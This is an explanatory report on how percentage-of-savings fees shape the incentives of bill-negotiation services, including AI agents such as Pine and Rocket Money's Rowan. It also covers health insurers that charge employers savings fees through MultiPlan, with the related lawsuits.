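Pine has changed its pricing several times. An early page, Pine AI's *Lower Your Cable or Internet Bill Without the Hassle*, offered a subscription at $30 a month or $300 a year and presented the lack of a percentage fee as an advantage over rivals. By September 2025, Pine was charging a percentage fee, according to Pine AI's *9 Best Rocket Money Alternatives in 2025 to Manage Your Money*. By June 2026, the fee applied only to the monthly plan. According to Pine AI's *Pricing & Billing FAQ*, users on that plan pay 20–30% of confirmed savings, while those on the annual plan pay only with credits, which Pine charges for calls and other work.

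Billshark, an older service, uses human negotiators and charges 40% of the savings. Consumer Reports resells the service as *Bill Negotiator*, promises "no bots", and charges its members 35%.

Rocket Money, a budgeting app once called Truebill, used to let users choose a fee between 35% and 60% of the first year's savings. Rocket Money's *Terms of service* (2026) ended that fee for negotiations requested on or after 2 November 2026. Negotiation now comes only with Premium+, a $15-a-month subscription. The plan also includes Rowan, an AI agent that can renegotiate bills and that Rocket Companies (2026) developed with Anthropic and launched in August.

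| Service | Fee for a successful negotiation | Savings counted |
|---|---|---|
| Pine, monthly plan | 20–30% | "Confirmed" savings |
| Pine, annual plan | Credits only | None |
| Billshark | 40% | Up to 24 projected months |
| Rocket Money, before 2 November 2026 | 35–60%, chosen by the user | 12 projected months |
| Rocket Money Premium+ | Nothing beyond the subscription | None |

### How much work a percentage pays for

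A provider that keeps a share a of the savings chooses its effort e to maximise

a·S(e) − c(e),

where S is the savings and c is the provider's cost. It keeps working until one more dollar of work saves only 1/a dollars. At a 20% share, it stops once a dollar of work saves less than $5. The provider and the user together would gain from any work that saves more than it costs.

Suppose one more call would cost Pine $5 and save the user $20. With a 20% share of the savings, Pine would earn $4 from the call, for a net loss of $1, so it stops negotiating, even though the user would have kept $16.

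Suppose each call costs the agent's provider $5. The first call saves the user $140, and the next three add $40, $20 and $10. A 40% share would make the third call profitable, since the provider would earn $8 from it, but the user would then pay 40% of all his savings, including those from the first two calls.

| Provider's share | Calls made | Total savings | Fee | User keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
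| 10% | 1 | $140 | $14 | $126 |
| 20% | 2 | $180 | $36 | $144 |
| 40% | 3 | $200 | $80 | $120 |
| 60% | 4 | $210 | $126 | $84 |

Of these four shares, 20% is best for the user, even though the provider skips two calls that were worth making. A missed $20 therefore doesn't show that the share is too low. Estate agents, who earn a small share of a sale price, have a similarly weak reason to hold out for a better offer.

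Cheaper calls reduce this problem. If an automated call costs 50 cents, a provider that keeps 20% of the savings will make any call that saves more than $2.50, which includes all four in the table. The user then keeps $168. Pine says a typical call takes 20 to 45 minutes, which would cost $10 to $22.50 with a human negotiator paid $30 an hour. An AI agent can therefore work for a much smaller share than a person and still have a reason to call again.

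### Why a fixed percentage can be a sensible contract

A user who knew every tactic available to the agent, and how much effort each one took, could design a better contract than a flat percentage, but in practice users know very little about these tactics. Gabriel Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) models this situation. In the model, the person paying knows only some of the agent's options and judges each contract by the worst result it could lead to. Carroll proved that no contract then gives the payer a better guarantee than paying the agent a suitably chosen fixed share of the result.

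Suppose the user knows of one method, a phone call that costs the agent c₀ and saves S₀ on average. The agent will switch to a method the user doesn't know about only if it earns at least as much that way. Since no method can cost less than nothing, any method it switches to must save at least S₀ − c₀/a. The user keeps the rest of the savings after the fee, so he is sure of at least

(1 − a)(S₀ − c₀/a).

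Suppose a negotiation agent keeps 20% of the savings and chooses the method that earns it the most profit. If a phone call costs the agent $8 and saves $200 on average, the agent earns $40 and keeps $32 after the cost of the call. It would switch to a cheaper method only if that method earned it at least $32, so even a free method would have to save at least $160 on average. The user keeps 80% of the savings and so gets at least $128 on average, whichever method the agent chooses.

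A fixed bonus gives no such protection. If the user promised $40 for any reduction, the agent would earn as much from the call as it does with a 20% share. But if it found that an online form produces a one-off $10 credit at almost no cost, it would submit the form instead and collect $40, leaving the user $30 worse off. With a 20% share, the agent would earn $2 from the form and $32 from the call after costs, so it would make the call.

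The share with the best guarantee is √(c₀/S₀), which is 20% in this example. It would be 40% if the call cost the agent $32, and 10% if it cost $2. So Billshark's 40% is easier to justify for human negotiators who spend an hour on hold than it would be for software.

Carroll's result assumes that both sides can measure what the user gains. The guarantee fails if the agent can increase the counted savings without benefiting the user, either by accepting worse terms in other parts of the deal or by counting savings the user never receives.

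### What the percentage leaves out

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an agent who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If doing more of one task makes the others harder, paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher rewarded for test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity. In such cases, weak incentives or a fixed wage can work better than strong incentives.

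In bill negotiation, the price is measured, but other results, such as service quality, contract length and the user's privacy, are not.

A reviewer at The Ways to Wealth got $20 a month off a cable and internet bill because Rocket Money moved the account to a different plan. At the lowest fee of 35%, that cost $84. The fee would have been the same whether the new plan was just as good or worse. Rocket Money promises in its *Bill Negotiation savings process* never to downgrade a plan or remove features without approval, and Billshark's *How can we help?* contains a similar promise. These limits fit Holmström and Milgrom's theory, which also considers restricting what agents may do. But they help only if the user and the service agree on what counts as a downgrade, and Billshark warns that reversing an unwanted change depends on the phone or cable company.

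A longer contract can increase the counted savings. Experian's *Take control of your bills*, which describes a similar service, says savings most commonly last 12 months but can last up to 24 months for users who agree to a new contract. Suppose a cable company offers either $20 off per month for 12 months with no commitment, or $15 off per month for 24 months with one. Billshark's method would count savings of $240 for the first offer and $360 for the second, so its 40% fee would be $96 or $144. If the user moves house after a year, he will have saved $240 under the first offer but only $180 under the second, before any penalty for leaving early. Billshark would earn $48 more upfront from the offer that is worse for him. It does require users to say beforehand if they plan to cancel or switch within the next year, but that requirement would not cover this user's move because it happens after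 the year ends.

Providers don't earn a higher fee for protecting users' privacy either. To negotiate a bill, Rocket Money may need the user's account number, password and PIN. The user also agrees that its staff may pose as the account holder if necessary, which Rob Berger's *Rocket Money Review* lists as a caveat. Both Rocket Money and Billshark reserve the right to share users' information with "referral partners", among others, as needed to provide the service. A provider that collected less data and deleted it sooner might negotiate less well.

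Using software may reduce one part of the problem. An AI agent can read a contract in seconds, so checking for a data limit needn't take time away from another phone call. But this speed doesn't help when the company offers a lower price in exchange for something else, because an agent paid only for lowering the price still has a reason to accept.

### Charging for savings that have not happened yet

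Billshark bases its fee on projected savings, as Rocket Money did until November. Projected savings are the monthly reduction multiplied by the number of months it should last, while realised savings are what the user has saved by a given date. In Consumer Reports' example, Billshark cuts a bill by $20 a month for 12 months. The projected savings are $240, so the 40% fee is $96, and the user gains only if the reduction lasts at least five months.

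| Months the reduction lasts | Realised savings | Gain or loss after a $96 fee | Fee as a share of realised savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $60 | −$36 | 160% |
| 5 | $100 | $4 | 96% |
| 8 | $160 | $64 | 60% |
| 12 | $240 | $144 | 40% |

The table leaves out any refund or credit. The break-even point is the percentage fee multiplied by the number of projected months, regardless of the size of the discount. A 40% fee on 12 months of projected savings takes 4.8 months to recover, and a 60% fee takes 7.2. If Billshark counts 24 months, a 40% fee takes 9.6 months to recover.

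A user who leaves early can get some of the fee back, but not necessarily in cash. If a service ends unexpectedly, Billshark offers a credit for the unused months, usable only on its other services. The user must request it within 30 days and prove the termination date. Rocket Money reduces an unpaid invoice proportionally, but gives users who have paid in advance a credit towards future negotiations. That credit has little obvious use now that new negotiations are free.

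On its early page, Pine criticised rivals for charging even if a promised discount never reached the bill. The criticism was partly unfair to Billshark, which now recalculates the fee and refunds any overpayment when the phone company doesn't honour the new rate. But the user has to notice the missing discount and report it within 30 days of Billshark's invoice. Otherwise Billshark treats the savings as correct and the fee stands. Since a new rate usually appears on the next monthly bill, a user who doesn't check that bill may miss the deadline.

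The provider could instead charge 40% of the savings on each month's bill. In the example, the user would pay $8 a month for as long as the discount lasted and could never owe more than he had saved. The provider would have a reason to make sure the discount was applied and continued. But it would have to wait longer to be paid and keep checking the user's bills, and it would probably charge a higher percentage to make up for discounts that end early. If discounts lasted nine months on average, it would need to charge about 53% to earn the same $96.

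Rocket Money's *Bill Negotiation charge explained* describes payment plans of up to 12 months, which match payments more closely to savings. However, the fee still depends on projected savings, and a user who doesn't set up a plan within 48 hours of the negotiation pays it all at once.

### Choosing the baseline

Even a discount that lasts a full year is a saving only if the user would otherwise have paid more. Billshark measures savings against the current rate, as confirmed by the phone or cable company, but uses a different baseline in several situations.

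If a discount is about to expire, the baseline is the higher rate that would follow. Under its old fee, Rocket Money similarly charged its usual percentage when it learned that a bill was about to rise from $100 to $120 and kept it at $100. At 40% of the avoided increase over 12 months, the user would owe $96, even though the bill hadn't changed. Avoiding the increase is a real benefit if it was certain to happen, but not if the user would have got the discount renewed by asking or switched to a competitor.

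If a user asks for a better service, Billshark uses the full price of the upgraded service as the baseline for calculating savings. Suppose he pays $80 a month for broadband and wants a faster connection that normally costs $120. Billshark gets it for $95. His bill goes up by $15, but Billshark counts a saving of $25 a month, and over 12 months its fee is $120. He may well be happy with that if he would have paid full price anyway, but if he would never have upgraded at that price, the baseline exaggerates his savings.

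Billshark's rule for cancelled services is harder to defend. If a user asks it to cancel part of a package and negotiate the rest, it measures savings against the entire original bill. Suppose a user pays $150 a month for television and internet. Dropping television saves $60, and Billshark negotiates another $10 off the internet. Its fee on 12 months of savings is $336, of which $288 comes from the user's own decision to give up television. The user could reduce the fee to $48 by cancelling television with the cable company before hiring Billshark.

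Billshark's other rules seem fairer. It ignores later price rises that apply to everyone, which makes sense because the user would have paid them on the old rate too. It also doesn't raise the baseline when the negotiation brings an unrequested upgrade as a perk.

In each of these cases the phone company states the alternative price. It has no obvious reason to understate that price, since a high list price makes its discount look generous. Billshark also earns more when the alternative price is high. The user, who wasn't on the call, is the only one of the three with a reason to question it.

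### Discounts the user could have got alone

Even an accurate comparison of the old and new bills doesn't show how much of the saving came from the service. An early Pine AI page cites a Consumer Reports figure that people have a 46% chance of saving money by calling customer service themselves. Pine AI claims a 93% success rate for its own negotiations. The two figures may come from very different users and bills, but they can illustrate how some of Pine AI's customers might have saved money without it.

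Suppose 100 users hire Pine and 93 save $240 each, while 46 of the 100 would have saved the same amount by calling the company themselves. If Pine keeps 20% of the savings, it collects $4,464. Before fees, its users save $11,280 more than they would have on their own, so the fees take about 40% of the additional savings. At a 40% share, the fees would take 79%.

This comparison understates the service's value if most of its users would never have called, since they would otherwise have received no discount. Those who would have called still save time. A user who avoids a 45-minute call and gets the same $240 discount pays $48 at a 20% share, or $64 per hour saved. At a 40% share, the fee is $96, or $128 per hour. Some people would pay that to avoid arguing with a cable company, but they would be paying for convenience rather than a lower bill.

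A service could measure what it adds by picking some applicants at random, delaying their negotiations by a few months and comparing their bills with those of the users it helped at once. The published success rates and average savings can't measure this, because they don't account for what users would have paid without the service.

### Taking only the easy cases

A provider paid only when it succeeds has a reason to avoid difficult bills. Suppose a negotiation costs the provider $5 and a success saves the user $240. At a 20% share, the provider earns $48 from each success. It will take a case with a 90% chance of success but decline one with a 10% chance, which would bring in only $4.80 on average. Yet trying the second case would save the user $24 on average, nearly five times the cost of the negotiation.

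A bill-negotiation provider's high success rate may reflect careful selection of cases as much as skilled negotiation. For example, if easy cases succeed 90% of the time and hard ones 10%, a provider that accepts equal numbers of both succeeds 50% of the time, while one that accepts only easy cases succeeds 90% of the time. Billshark claims a 90% success rate and, like Rocket Money, reserves the right to decline requests at its discretion. Neither company publishes how many it declines.

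Providers earn the most from users who have overpaid for years. The business newsletter Trends.vc describes a parent with a decade-old cable account, forgotten subscriptions and a hospital bill as "the highest-yield household for a negotiation agent". Such people may also benefit the most from help, so favoring them isn't necessarily bad, but users with modest bills or stubborn suppliers lose out.

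Pine's partial solution in March 2026 was to ask for a non-refundable fee, starting at $3, for long shots such as disputing a "non-refundable" charge. In the example, that fee would make the hard case profitable to accept, since Pine would collect $7.80 on average and spend $5. But the fee gives Pine no additional reason to work on the case. It would make $2.80 on average by negotiating and $3 by taking the fee and doing nothing, so users would have to rely on Pine's honesty and its concern for its reputation.

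### EPIC's complaint about Rocket Money

In 2022 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to investigate Rocket Money. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Rocket Companies, Inc*, EPIC alleged that the app manipulated users into choosing a high negotiation fee. According to the complaint, the first screen suggested 50% of the savings. A small grey link led to a slider that ran from 30% to 70%, with a message that most people chose 50%. On savings of $240, a user who accepted the suggestion would have paid $120 instead of the minimum $72.

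EPIC also alleged that Rocket Money charged its fee upfront, based on a full year's projected savings, without explaining this clearly during sign-up. A user who chose a 50% fee would need six months to recover it. In EPIC's example, someone who planned to move in three months would lose money. EPIC called the refund process burdensome and objected that refunds came only as credit towards more negotiations.

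These are allegations by an advocacy group, and there is no known public reply from Rocket Money or ruling by the bureau. Rocket Money's later terms confirm that it charged a percentage of 12 months' savings and gave credit to users who had paid in advance, but they don't show whether the earlier screens misled anyone. The terms also require users to disclose any plan to cancel or switch within a year, which could prevent the loss in EPIC's example.

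After the complaint, Rocket Money raised its minimum fee from the 30% that EPIC reported to 35%. Before it dropped the fee in November 2026, its help pages plainly stated the fee range and that the fee was based on first-year savings. There is no evidence that the complaint led Rocket Money to drop the fee.

It is also unclear whether choosing a higher percentage on the slider got users a larger discount. In the effort model, a provider with a larger share makes more calls. But Rocket Money tells users that its negotiators take the largest reduction available that doesn't mean a worse plan or fewer features. If they did this for every user, someone who chose 60% got the same discount as someone who chose 35%, and the extra fee was effectively a tip.

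### Replacing the percentage with a subscription

Rocket Money's Premium+ and Pine's annual plan avoid most disputes over how much a user saved, because neither fee depends on a baseline. A year of Premium+ costs $180 before tax, the same as a 40% fee on $450 of savings. A user who saves $240 and keeps the plan for a year just for the negotiation would pay $84 more than under a 40% fee. If he joins for a month, gets the discount and then downgrades, he pays $15.

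The subscription also removes the provider's direct reward for negotiating a better discount. The extra $5 call, which earned the provider $4 under the 20% fee, now earns nothing unless it makes the user more likely to renew. If the user's future renewals are worth $108 to the provider, as in the earlier subscription example, the call pays for itself only if it reduces his chance of leaving by about 4.6 percentage points.

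Two features of Premium+ fit this change in incentives. Rocket Money allows users only one negotiation at a time (*Introduction to Premium+*), which limits the work that a $15 fee has to cover. A user with four bills has to negotiate them one after another, and may need to keep paying the $15 fee until the last is done. Rocket Money also ended automatic renegotiation on the day it stopped taking a share of the savings from new requests. Renegotiating an expired discount could previously earn the company another share, but now it would only add to costs. Billshark, which still takes 40% of savings, continues to offer automatic renegotiation. Rocket Money may have had other reasons for both decisions.

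Pine's credits give it mixed incentives. While a user has credits left, Pine saves money by keeping the work short. Once the credits run out, Pine can gain from longer jobs if the user buys more, much like a provider that bills by the token. The user also takes on some of the risk of failure, because a failed attempt can use up credits, an issue raised in Pine's FAQ, whereas a failed negotiation under the percentage fee costs nothing.

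Premium+ doesn't remove conflicts that come from sellers either. Rocket Money shows sponsored offers, which it promises to label, and discloses that payment can affect the order in which products appear. Its parent company also sells mortgages and loans. The best advice for a user whose broadband bill is too high may be to switch to a company that hasn't paid Rocket Money to appear in its app.

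## Health-plan claims priced for a share of the savings

A user who hires a bill negotiator pays both the bill and the fee, so a bad trade-off between them costs the person who agreed to the contract. In US health insurance, the employer often pays the fee on the savings, while its workers may have to pay whatever the insurer cut from the bill.

The software behind these cuts uses an algorithm, not a language-model agent, to price each medical bill. But its use shows how companies behave when they are paid a share of the savings, on a far larger scale than Pine or Billshark, and some of the evidence is sworn testimony.

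### The employer, the insurer, MultiPlan and the patient

Americans most commonly get health coverage through an employer that funds its own plan. The employer hires an insurer to run the plan, and the insurer processes claims and pays them with the employer's money.

Insurers agree on prices in advance with doctors in their networks, but they have to decide how much of an out-of-network doctor's bill to pay. Many consult MultiPlan, a data company now called Claritev. Its Data iSight software recommends a payment, typically lower than the bill. The doctor can accept this as full payment or bill the patient for the rest.

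The insurer and MultiPlan often both charge the employer a percentage of the difference. According to the New York Times' *Insurers reap hidden fees by slashing payments. You may get the bill* (2024), MultiPlan estimates that it reaches more than 100,000 health plans covering over 60 million people. In 2023 it recommended against paying nearly $23 billion in medical bills.

### The fee on a $10,000 bill

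The fee follows a simple formula:

fee = percentage × (amount billed − amount paid).

The table applies a single fee of 30% and leaves out any part of the cost that the patient would owe anyway.

| | First payment | Lower payment | Higher bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount billed | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Amount paid to the doctor | $6,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Counted savings | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |
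| Fee at 30% | $1,200 | $2,400 | $4,200 |
| Employer's total cost | $7,200 | $4,400 | $10,200 |
| Balance the patient may owe | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |

Cutting the payment on a $10,000 bill from $6,000 to $2,000 doubles the fee from $1,200 to $2,400, and the employer still spends $2,800 less. If the doctor bills the patient for the balance, the patient owes $4,000 more, which equals the employer's $2,800 saving plus the extra $1,200 in fees. The lower payment has then only moved the cost to the patient. If the doctor gives up the balance, the doctor bears the loss. That may be a good result if $10,000 was an unreasonable price, but the fee is the same whether or not it was.

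A patient usually has no say in the fee. The employer has some reason to protect its workers, since they may complain or leave, but it may never hear about the bills they receive.

The last column shows that a higher bill also raises the fee. The doctor receives $6,000 whether the bill is $10,000 or $20,000, but the employer pays $3,000 more in fees for the larger bill. So an insurer on this contract earns more when doctors' list prices go up. Doctors who expect a deep cut also have a reason to bill more, since they hope the reduced payment will still be enough.

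High bills are also the insurers' best argument for these programmes. Cigna told the Times that some doctors and hospitals outside its network had tried to charge up to 1,904% of what they charge Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. An employer that would otherwise pay a $20,000 bill in full saves $9,800 by paying $10,200, even though $4,200 of that is a fee.

### Fees larger than the doctor's payment

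A fee of 30% of the savings exceeds the doctor's payment whenever the doctor gets less than about 23% of the bill. Cigna collected $4.47 million from employers for processing claims from eight addiction-treatment centres in California, while the centres received $2.56 million, according to court records cited by the Times. MultiPlan took $1.22 million. In September 2026 another ten addiction-treatment companies accused Cigna of paying them 16.42% of covered charges while collecting fees tied to the reductions, according to Beinsure's *Cigna sued over out-of-network addiction treatment payments* (2026). If Cigna's fee was 30%, it would have been about 25% of the charges, or about one and a half times what the companies received.

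A single bill can also produce a large fee. Becker's Payer Issues' *Investigation reveals UnitedHealth, Cigna, Aetna made millions in fees from out-of-network claims* reports that UnitedHealthcare charged a New Jersey trucking company $50,000 on one hospital bill. If the fee was 35% of the savings, the bill was reduced by about $143,000.

Two UnitedHealthcare executives testified that the company earned about $1 billion a year from its out-of-network savings programmes, including its work with MultiPlan. The American Hospital Association's *Following NYT Investigation, AHA Urges DOL to Investigate Actions of MultiPlan* (2024) attributes the whole amount to MultiPlan, which overstates what the New York Times reported. The association represents hospitals that want higher payments, so it has an interest in the dispute.

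The Times relied mainly on individual cases to show harm to patients. One woman needed a second operation after heart surgery. Her insurer paid the surgeon $5,449.27, leaving her with a bill of more than $100,000. A fertility patient had to pay thousands of dollars that her insurer's statement had labelled "you saved". These cases show how large the harm can be, but the number of patients who receive such bills remains unclear from them.

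The cuts also affected providers who had not overcharged. A therapist in rural Virginia charged the state's rates for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, to treat children with autism. An Aetna subsidiary, using MultiPlan's calculations, told her that fair payment was less than half of that. She didn't bill the parents for the rest, but she will no longer accept patients with similar insurance. The insurer would count the whole cut as a saving, although some families now have one fewer therapist to choose from.

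### A fee only when the doctor accepts

The insurers told the Times that MultiPlan helps them control employers' costs. UnitedHealthcare said employers negotiate and accept the fee, and it blamed "egregious" charges by out-of-network doctors. Aetna said it offered employers ways to reduce the risk of unexpected bills. MultiPlan rejected the article's account of its business and said its customers rely on it to avoid costly negotiations.

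Cigna's defence was more specific. It said that the fee was transparent to employers, that it did not influence payments to doctors, and that Cigna collected no fee if the patient was billed for the balance. This last rule, if Cigna applies it consistently, changes the incentive considerably. Suppose nine in ten doctors would accept $6,000 on a $10,000 bill without charging the patient, but only three in ten would accept $2,000. With a fee of 30% of the savings, an insurer under Cigna's rule would earn an average of $1,080 from the higher payment and $720 from the lower one, so it would prefer to pay $6,000. Without the rule, it would earn $1,200 from the higher payment and $2,400 from the lower one, so it would prefer to pay $2,000.

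Under the rule, the insurer loses its fee only if it finds out that the doctor has billed the patient, which gives it a reason not to check. The rule also doesn't help a doctor who absorbs the loss. In a case like the Virginia therapist's, an insurer following Cigna's rule would still collect its full fee.

Zuckerman Spaeder, the law firm for plaintiffs suing UnitedHealthcare, alleges that the insurer charges employers as much as 35% of the discount on a doctor's bill, whether or not the doctor agrees to it. If so, the insurer can earn a fee by declaring a saving that the doctor never accepted.

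### Changing the software's settings

MultiPlan has marketed its prices as independent of insurers. The Capitol Forum's *Multiplan's 'Independent' Prices Can Be Set by Insurers, Sources Allege* (2022) challenges that description, citing unnamed sources who said that insurers could at first cap the prices Data iSight produced and, from about 2015, could in effect choose a target price. Sean Crandell, a MultiPlan executive, testified in a Nevada trial that the software calculates an amount and MultiPlan then applies any overrides set by the client. In 2018, MultiPlan wrote that insurers could use "guardrails" to keep payments above or below a benchmark.

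An override can have a good purpose, such as stopping the software from recommending an absurdly low payment. But when an insurer can lower the recommended payment and keep a share of the difference, it has some control over its own fee.

The Capitol Forum describes a 2019 case in which UnitedHealth allegedly used this control to protect its income. The Capitol Forum reviewed several of the company's contracts with employers, which set savings fees at about 29% to 35%. UnitedHealth had expected the amounts that out-of-network doctors billed to rise by 8% in the first four months of that year, but they fell by 7%.

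Suppose an insurer's fee is 30% of the difference between what a doctor bills and what the insurer pays. Bills for a service averaged $1,000 last year, and the insurer expects them to average $1,080 this year, but they average $930. If it pays doctors $600, the counted saving is $330 instead of $480, and the fee is $99 instead of $144. To earn the expected $144, the insurer would have to cut the doctor's payment to $450. The fee can therefore push an insurer to make deeper cuts when doctors are already charging less.

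According to The Capitol Forum, UnitedHealth told MultiPlan to program a lower override for emergency doctors from March 2019. John Haben, a retired UnitedHealth executive, testified that the payment for one level of emergency care fell that month from $609.28 to $435.20. If the doctors' bills stayed the same, a 30% fee would have earned the insurer about $52 more per claim.

The testimony is good evidence that the payment fell and that insurers could change the software's output. It is weaker evidence of why UnitedHealth made the change, because a lower payment also reduced employers' costs. The timing fits the fee explanation, and trial testimony showed that the company's revenue from savings fees rose between 2016 and 2019 while total out-of-network charges fell. MultiPlan responded that it stood by its pricing methods and that its services were fair to all parties. UnitedHealth had earlier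 said its programmes protected people and employers from high charges.

The Nevada jury awarded the emergency doctors $60 million in punitive damages. In June 2025 the Nevada Supreme Court ruled for UnitedHealthcare on some of the claims and ordered a new calculation of the punitive award, but found that the company had not justified keeping the trial exhibits sealed. Sellers explains in *UnitedHealthcare not liable for out-of-network ER underpayments, Nevada Supreme Court rules* that the dispute was about what an insurer owes emergency doctors when they have no contract. The outcome therefore gives little guidance on whether an insurer may charge employers a savings fee.

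UnitedHealth had faced a similar controversy in 2009, when the New York attorney general concluded that insurers were underpaying claims with the help of a flawed database run by Ingenix, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. UnitedHealth paid $350 million to settle a related class action, and its executives expressed regret about the conflict of interest. The major insurers agreed to use an independent nonprofit database instead, but only for five years. Soon after that period ended in 2015, UnitedHealth was discussing price caps with MultiPlan, according to trial testimony.

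### Keeping doctors out of the network

Doctors set the billed amount that serves as the baseline for the fee, but insurers influence how often it applies because they decide which doctors to admit to their networks. *Lawsuit Claims UnitedHealth Overcharged Employee Benefit Plans Through 'Shared Savings' Scheme* describes a case in which the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealthcare refused to admit certain doctors, or ended their contracts, and then charged savings fees on their bills. They also allege that it paid some claims from large health systems inside its network at out-of-network rates, which again produced fees.

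Suppose a doctor who bills $10,000 for an operation offers to join the network and charge $4,000. If the insurer agrees, the employer pays $4,000 and no savings fee. If the insurer refuses and pays the doctor $3,000, it can claim a saving of $7,000 and charge the employer a $2,100 fee. The employer then pays $5,100, and the patient may owe the doctor the remaining $7,000. The insurer records a large saving in the second case, although the employer and the patient are both worse off.

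Insurers also have legitimate reasons to turn doctors away. If this doctor wanted $9,000 to join, refusing would probably save the employer money, and the threat of exclusion helps an insurer bargain with other doctors. To show that the fee influenced such a decision, the plaintiffs would need to know what prices the doctors had offered.

### Tiara Yachts and payment for correcting errors

MultiPlan's clients earn more by paying doctors less. A Michigan boat builder, by contrast, accuses its insurer of paying too much at first and then keeping a share of what it recovered.

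Tiara Yachts hired Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan to run its health plan from 2006 to 2018. According to the complaint, the insurer had promised that when a worker needed care in another state, it would pay the local Blue Cross company's rate. For some doctors outside the local company's network, the insurer instead paid whatever they charged, under a system rule called "flip logic". In January 2018 the insurer introduced a Shared Savings Program. It hired outside firms to recover past overpayments and prevent new ones, and kept 30% of the money recovered or saved.

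Suppose the correct payment for a treatment is $4,000, and the doctor bills $10,000.

| What the insurer does | Insurer's fee | Employer's final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $4,000 at once | $0 | $4,000 |
| Prepares to pay $10,000, then catches the error | $1,800 | $5,800 |
| Pays $10,000 and recovers $6,000 | $1,800 | $5,800 |
| Pays $10,000 and recovers $3,000 | $900 | $7,900 |

The insurer earns the most when it makes an error and corrects it in full, and earns nothing extra for getting the claim right the first time, which is what the employer hired it to do. An AI agent that paid a user's bills and kept 30% of any overpayments it later found would have the same conflict of interest.

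Tiara Yachts sued the insurer under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. Under that law, anyone who has discretion over how a plan is run, or control over its money, is a fiduciary and must act loyally for the plan. The trial court accepted that the insurer had not acted as a fiduciary and dismissed the case. On appeal, the insurer argued in its *Corrected Appellee Brief* (2024) that the contract fixed its fee and gave it no discretion over its own pay.

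In May 2025 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit disagreed in *Tiara Yachts, Inc. v. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan* (Bloomekatz, 2025). The court accepted that the contract fixed the percentage, but reasoned that the insurer could influence the total overpayments from which it took its 30%, because it decided which claims to pay and how much to pay for them. The court held that this was enough discretion to make the insurer a fiduciary when it paid itself. It had to assume that the complaint was true because it was deciding only whether the case could continue.

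The insurer cited two earlier cases in which other appeals courts found no fiduciary duty under similar fees. The Sixth Circuit said those cases differed from this one in who controlled the payments.

| Case | Who had the final say on payments | What the fee covered | Fiduciary when taking the fee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Central Valley* (2021) | The plan, which could reject the bill reviewer's advice | 30% of the difference between the bill and the payment | No |
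| *Massachusetts Laborers* (2023) | The plan | A share of recovered overpayments that third parties had caused | No |
| *Tiara Yachts* (2025) | The insurer | 30% of overpayments, including those the insurer had caused | Yes, if the allegations are true |

The contract in *Massachusetts Laborers* suggests a simple safeguard, which is to pay the administrator no savings fee for correcting its own errors. The two sides could still disagree about who caused an error, such as when a doctor uses a misleading billing code and the administrator's software fails to flag it. But the administrator would no longer have an obvious reason to leave flaws in its software uncorrected.

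Telling the employer about the fee was not enough. Tiara Yachts conceded that the insurer had disclosed the 30% fee, and the contract let the company dispute claims within 60 days and audit two years of them. But Tiara says it didn't know about flip logic, so it couldn't tell that the insurer was collecting a share of overpayments the insurer's own system had produced.

The fee cannot have been the insurer's original reason for adopting flip logic in 1997, because the savings programme began about 20 years later. But the fee could still have made the insurer less willing to fix the problem. Tiara Yachts says that internal emails show employees knew by 2017 that doctors were abusing the system.

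The company's *Plaintiff/Counter-Defendant's Renewed Motion to Compel Production of Interrogatory Responses and Documents* (2026) alleges that in 2016 the system paid $26.7 million on $30.5 million of charges across the insurer's customers, when correct processing would have limited the cost to $7.1 million. These figures imply overpayments of $19.6 million, although the motion gives the difference as $23 million, which is closer to the gap between the charges and the correct cost. If the insurer had recovered all $19.6 million and taken a 30% fee, it would have earned about $5.9 million, and its customers would have been worse off by that amount than if it had paid correctly.

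### Lawsuits and regulators up to late 2026

No court has yet decided whether the insurer did what Tiara Yachts alleges. In August 2025 the trial judge refused a new request to dismiss the case, according to Mealey's *Third-Party Administrator's Bid To Dismiss Remanded ERISA Suit Fails* (2025). In July 2026 the two sides were still arguing over documents, and Tiara Yachts complained that the insurer had blanked out a data field needed to identify the disputed claims.

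Later that month, the same judge issued a one-page order letting a second case against the insurer proceed, *Wesco, Inc. et al. v. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan* (Jonker, 2026). Wesco, a chain of petrol-station shops, wants to represent every employer that paid the savings fee, possibly thousands of them. Its largest single fee was $22,576, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *BCBS Michigan to face proposed class action over shared savings fees*. The insurer objects that the complaint doesn't connect any fee to a particular processing error. That connection matters because a fee for catching a doctor's false bill is much easier to defend than one for catching the insurer's own mistake.

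In October 2026, six large employers, including Kraft Heinz, Whirlpool and Ralph Lauren, sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it routinely paid false and inflated claims with the employers' money while keeping undisclosed fees (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). These are sophisticated buyers with large benefits departments, so if their allegations are true, small employers have little chance of noticing such fees on their own.

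Federal oversight of the plans is thin. The Labor Department agency responsible for most enforcement told the Times it had one investigator for every 8,800 health plans. In May 2024, Senators Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders wrote to MultiPlan that its fee appeared to create an improper conflict of interest, and asked whether the company's contracts disclaimed fiduciary status (Senate Finance Committee, 2024).

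In separate cases under competition law, doctors and hospitals accuse insurers of using MultiPlan's shared data and software to hold down payments together. Becker's Payer Issues' *What to know about MultiPlan's litigation saga* counts more than 100 of these lawsuits in one federal proceeding in Illinois, where a judge allowed the main claims to continue in June 2025. Arizona's attorney general filed a similar suit in June 2026. But in February 2026 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against a group of anaesthetists. The court accepted that low payments might hurt them but held that this was not the kind of injury competition law covers, according to Bloomberg Law's *MultiPlan, UnitedHealth Beat Appeal Over Reimbursement Rates* (2026).

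MultiPlan, now called Claritev, denies wrongdoing and says it neither sets payment rates nor makes the final decision on any claim. A similar point helped the bill reviewer in *Central Valley*, because the plan that paid the reviewer's fee was free to reject its advice. In MultiPlan's case, the insurer often decides whether to accept the recommendation, and it earns a larger fee when the recommended payment is low.

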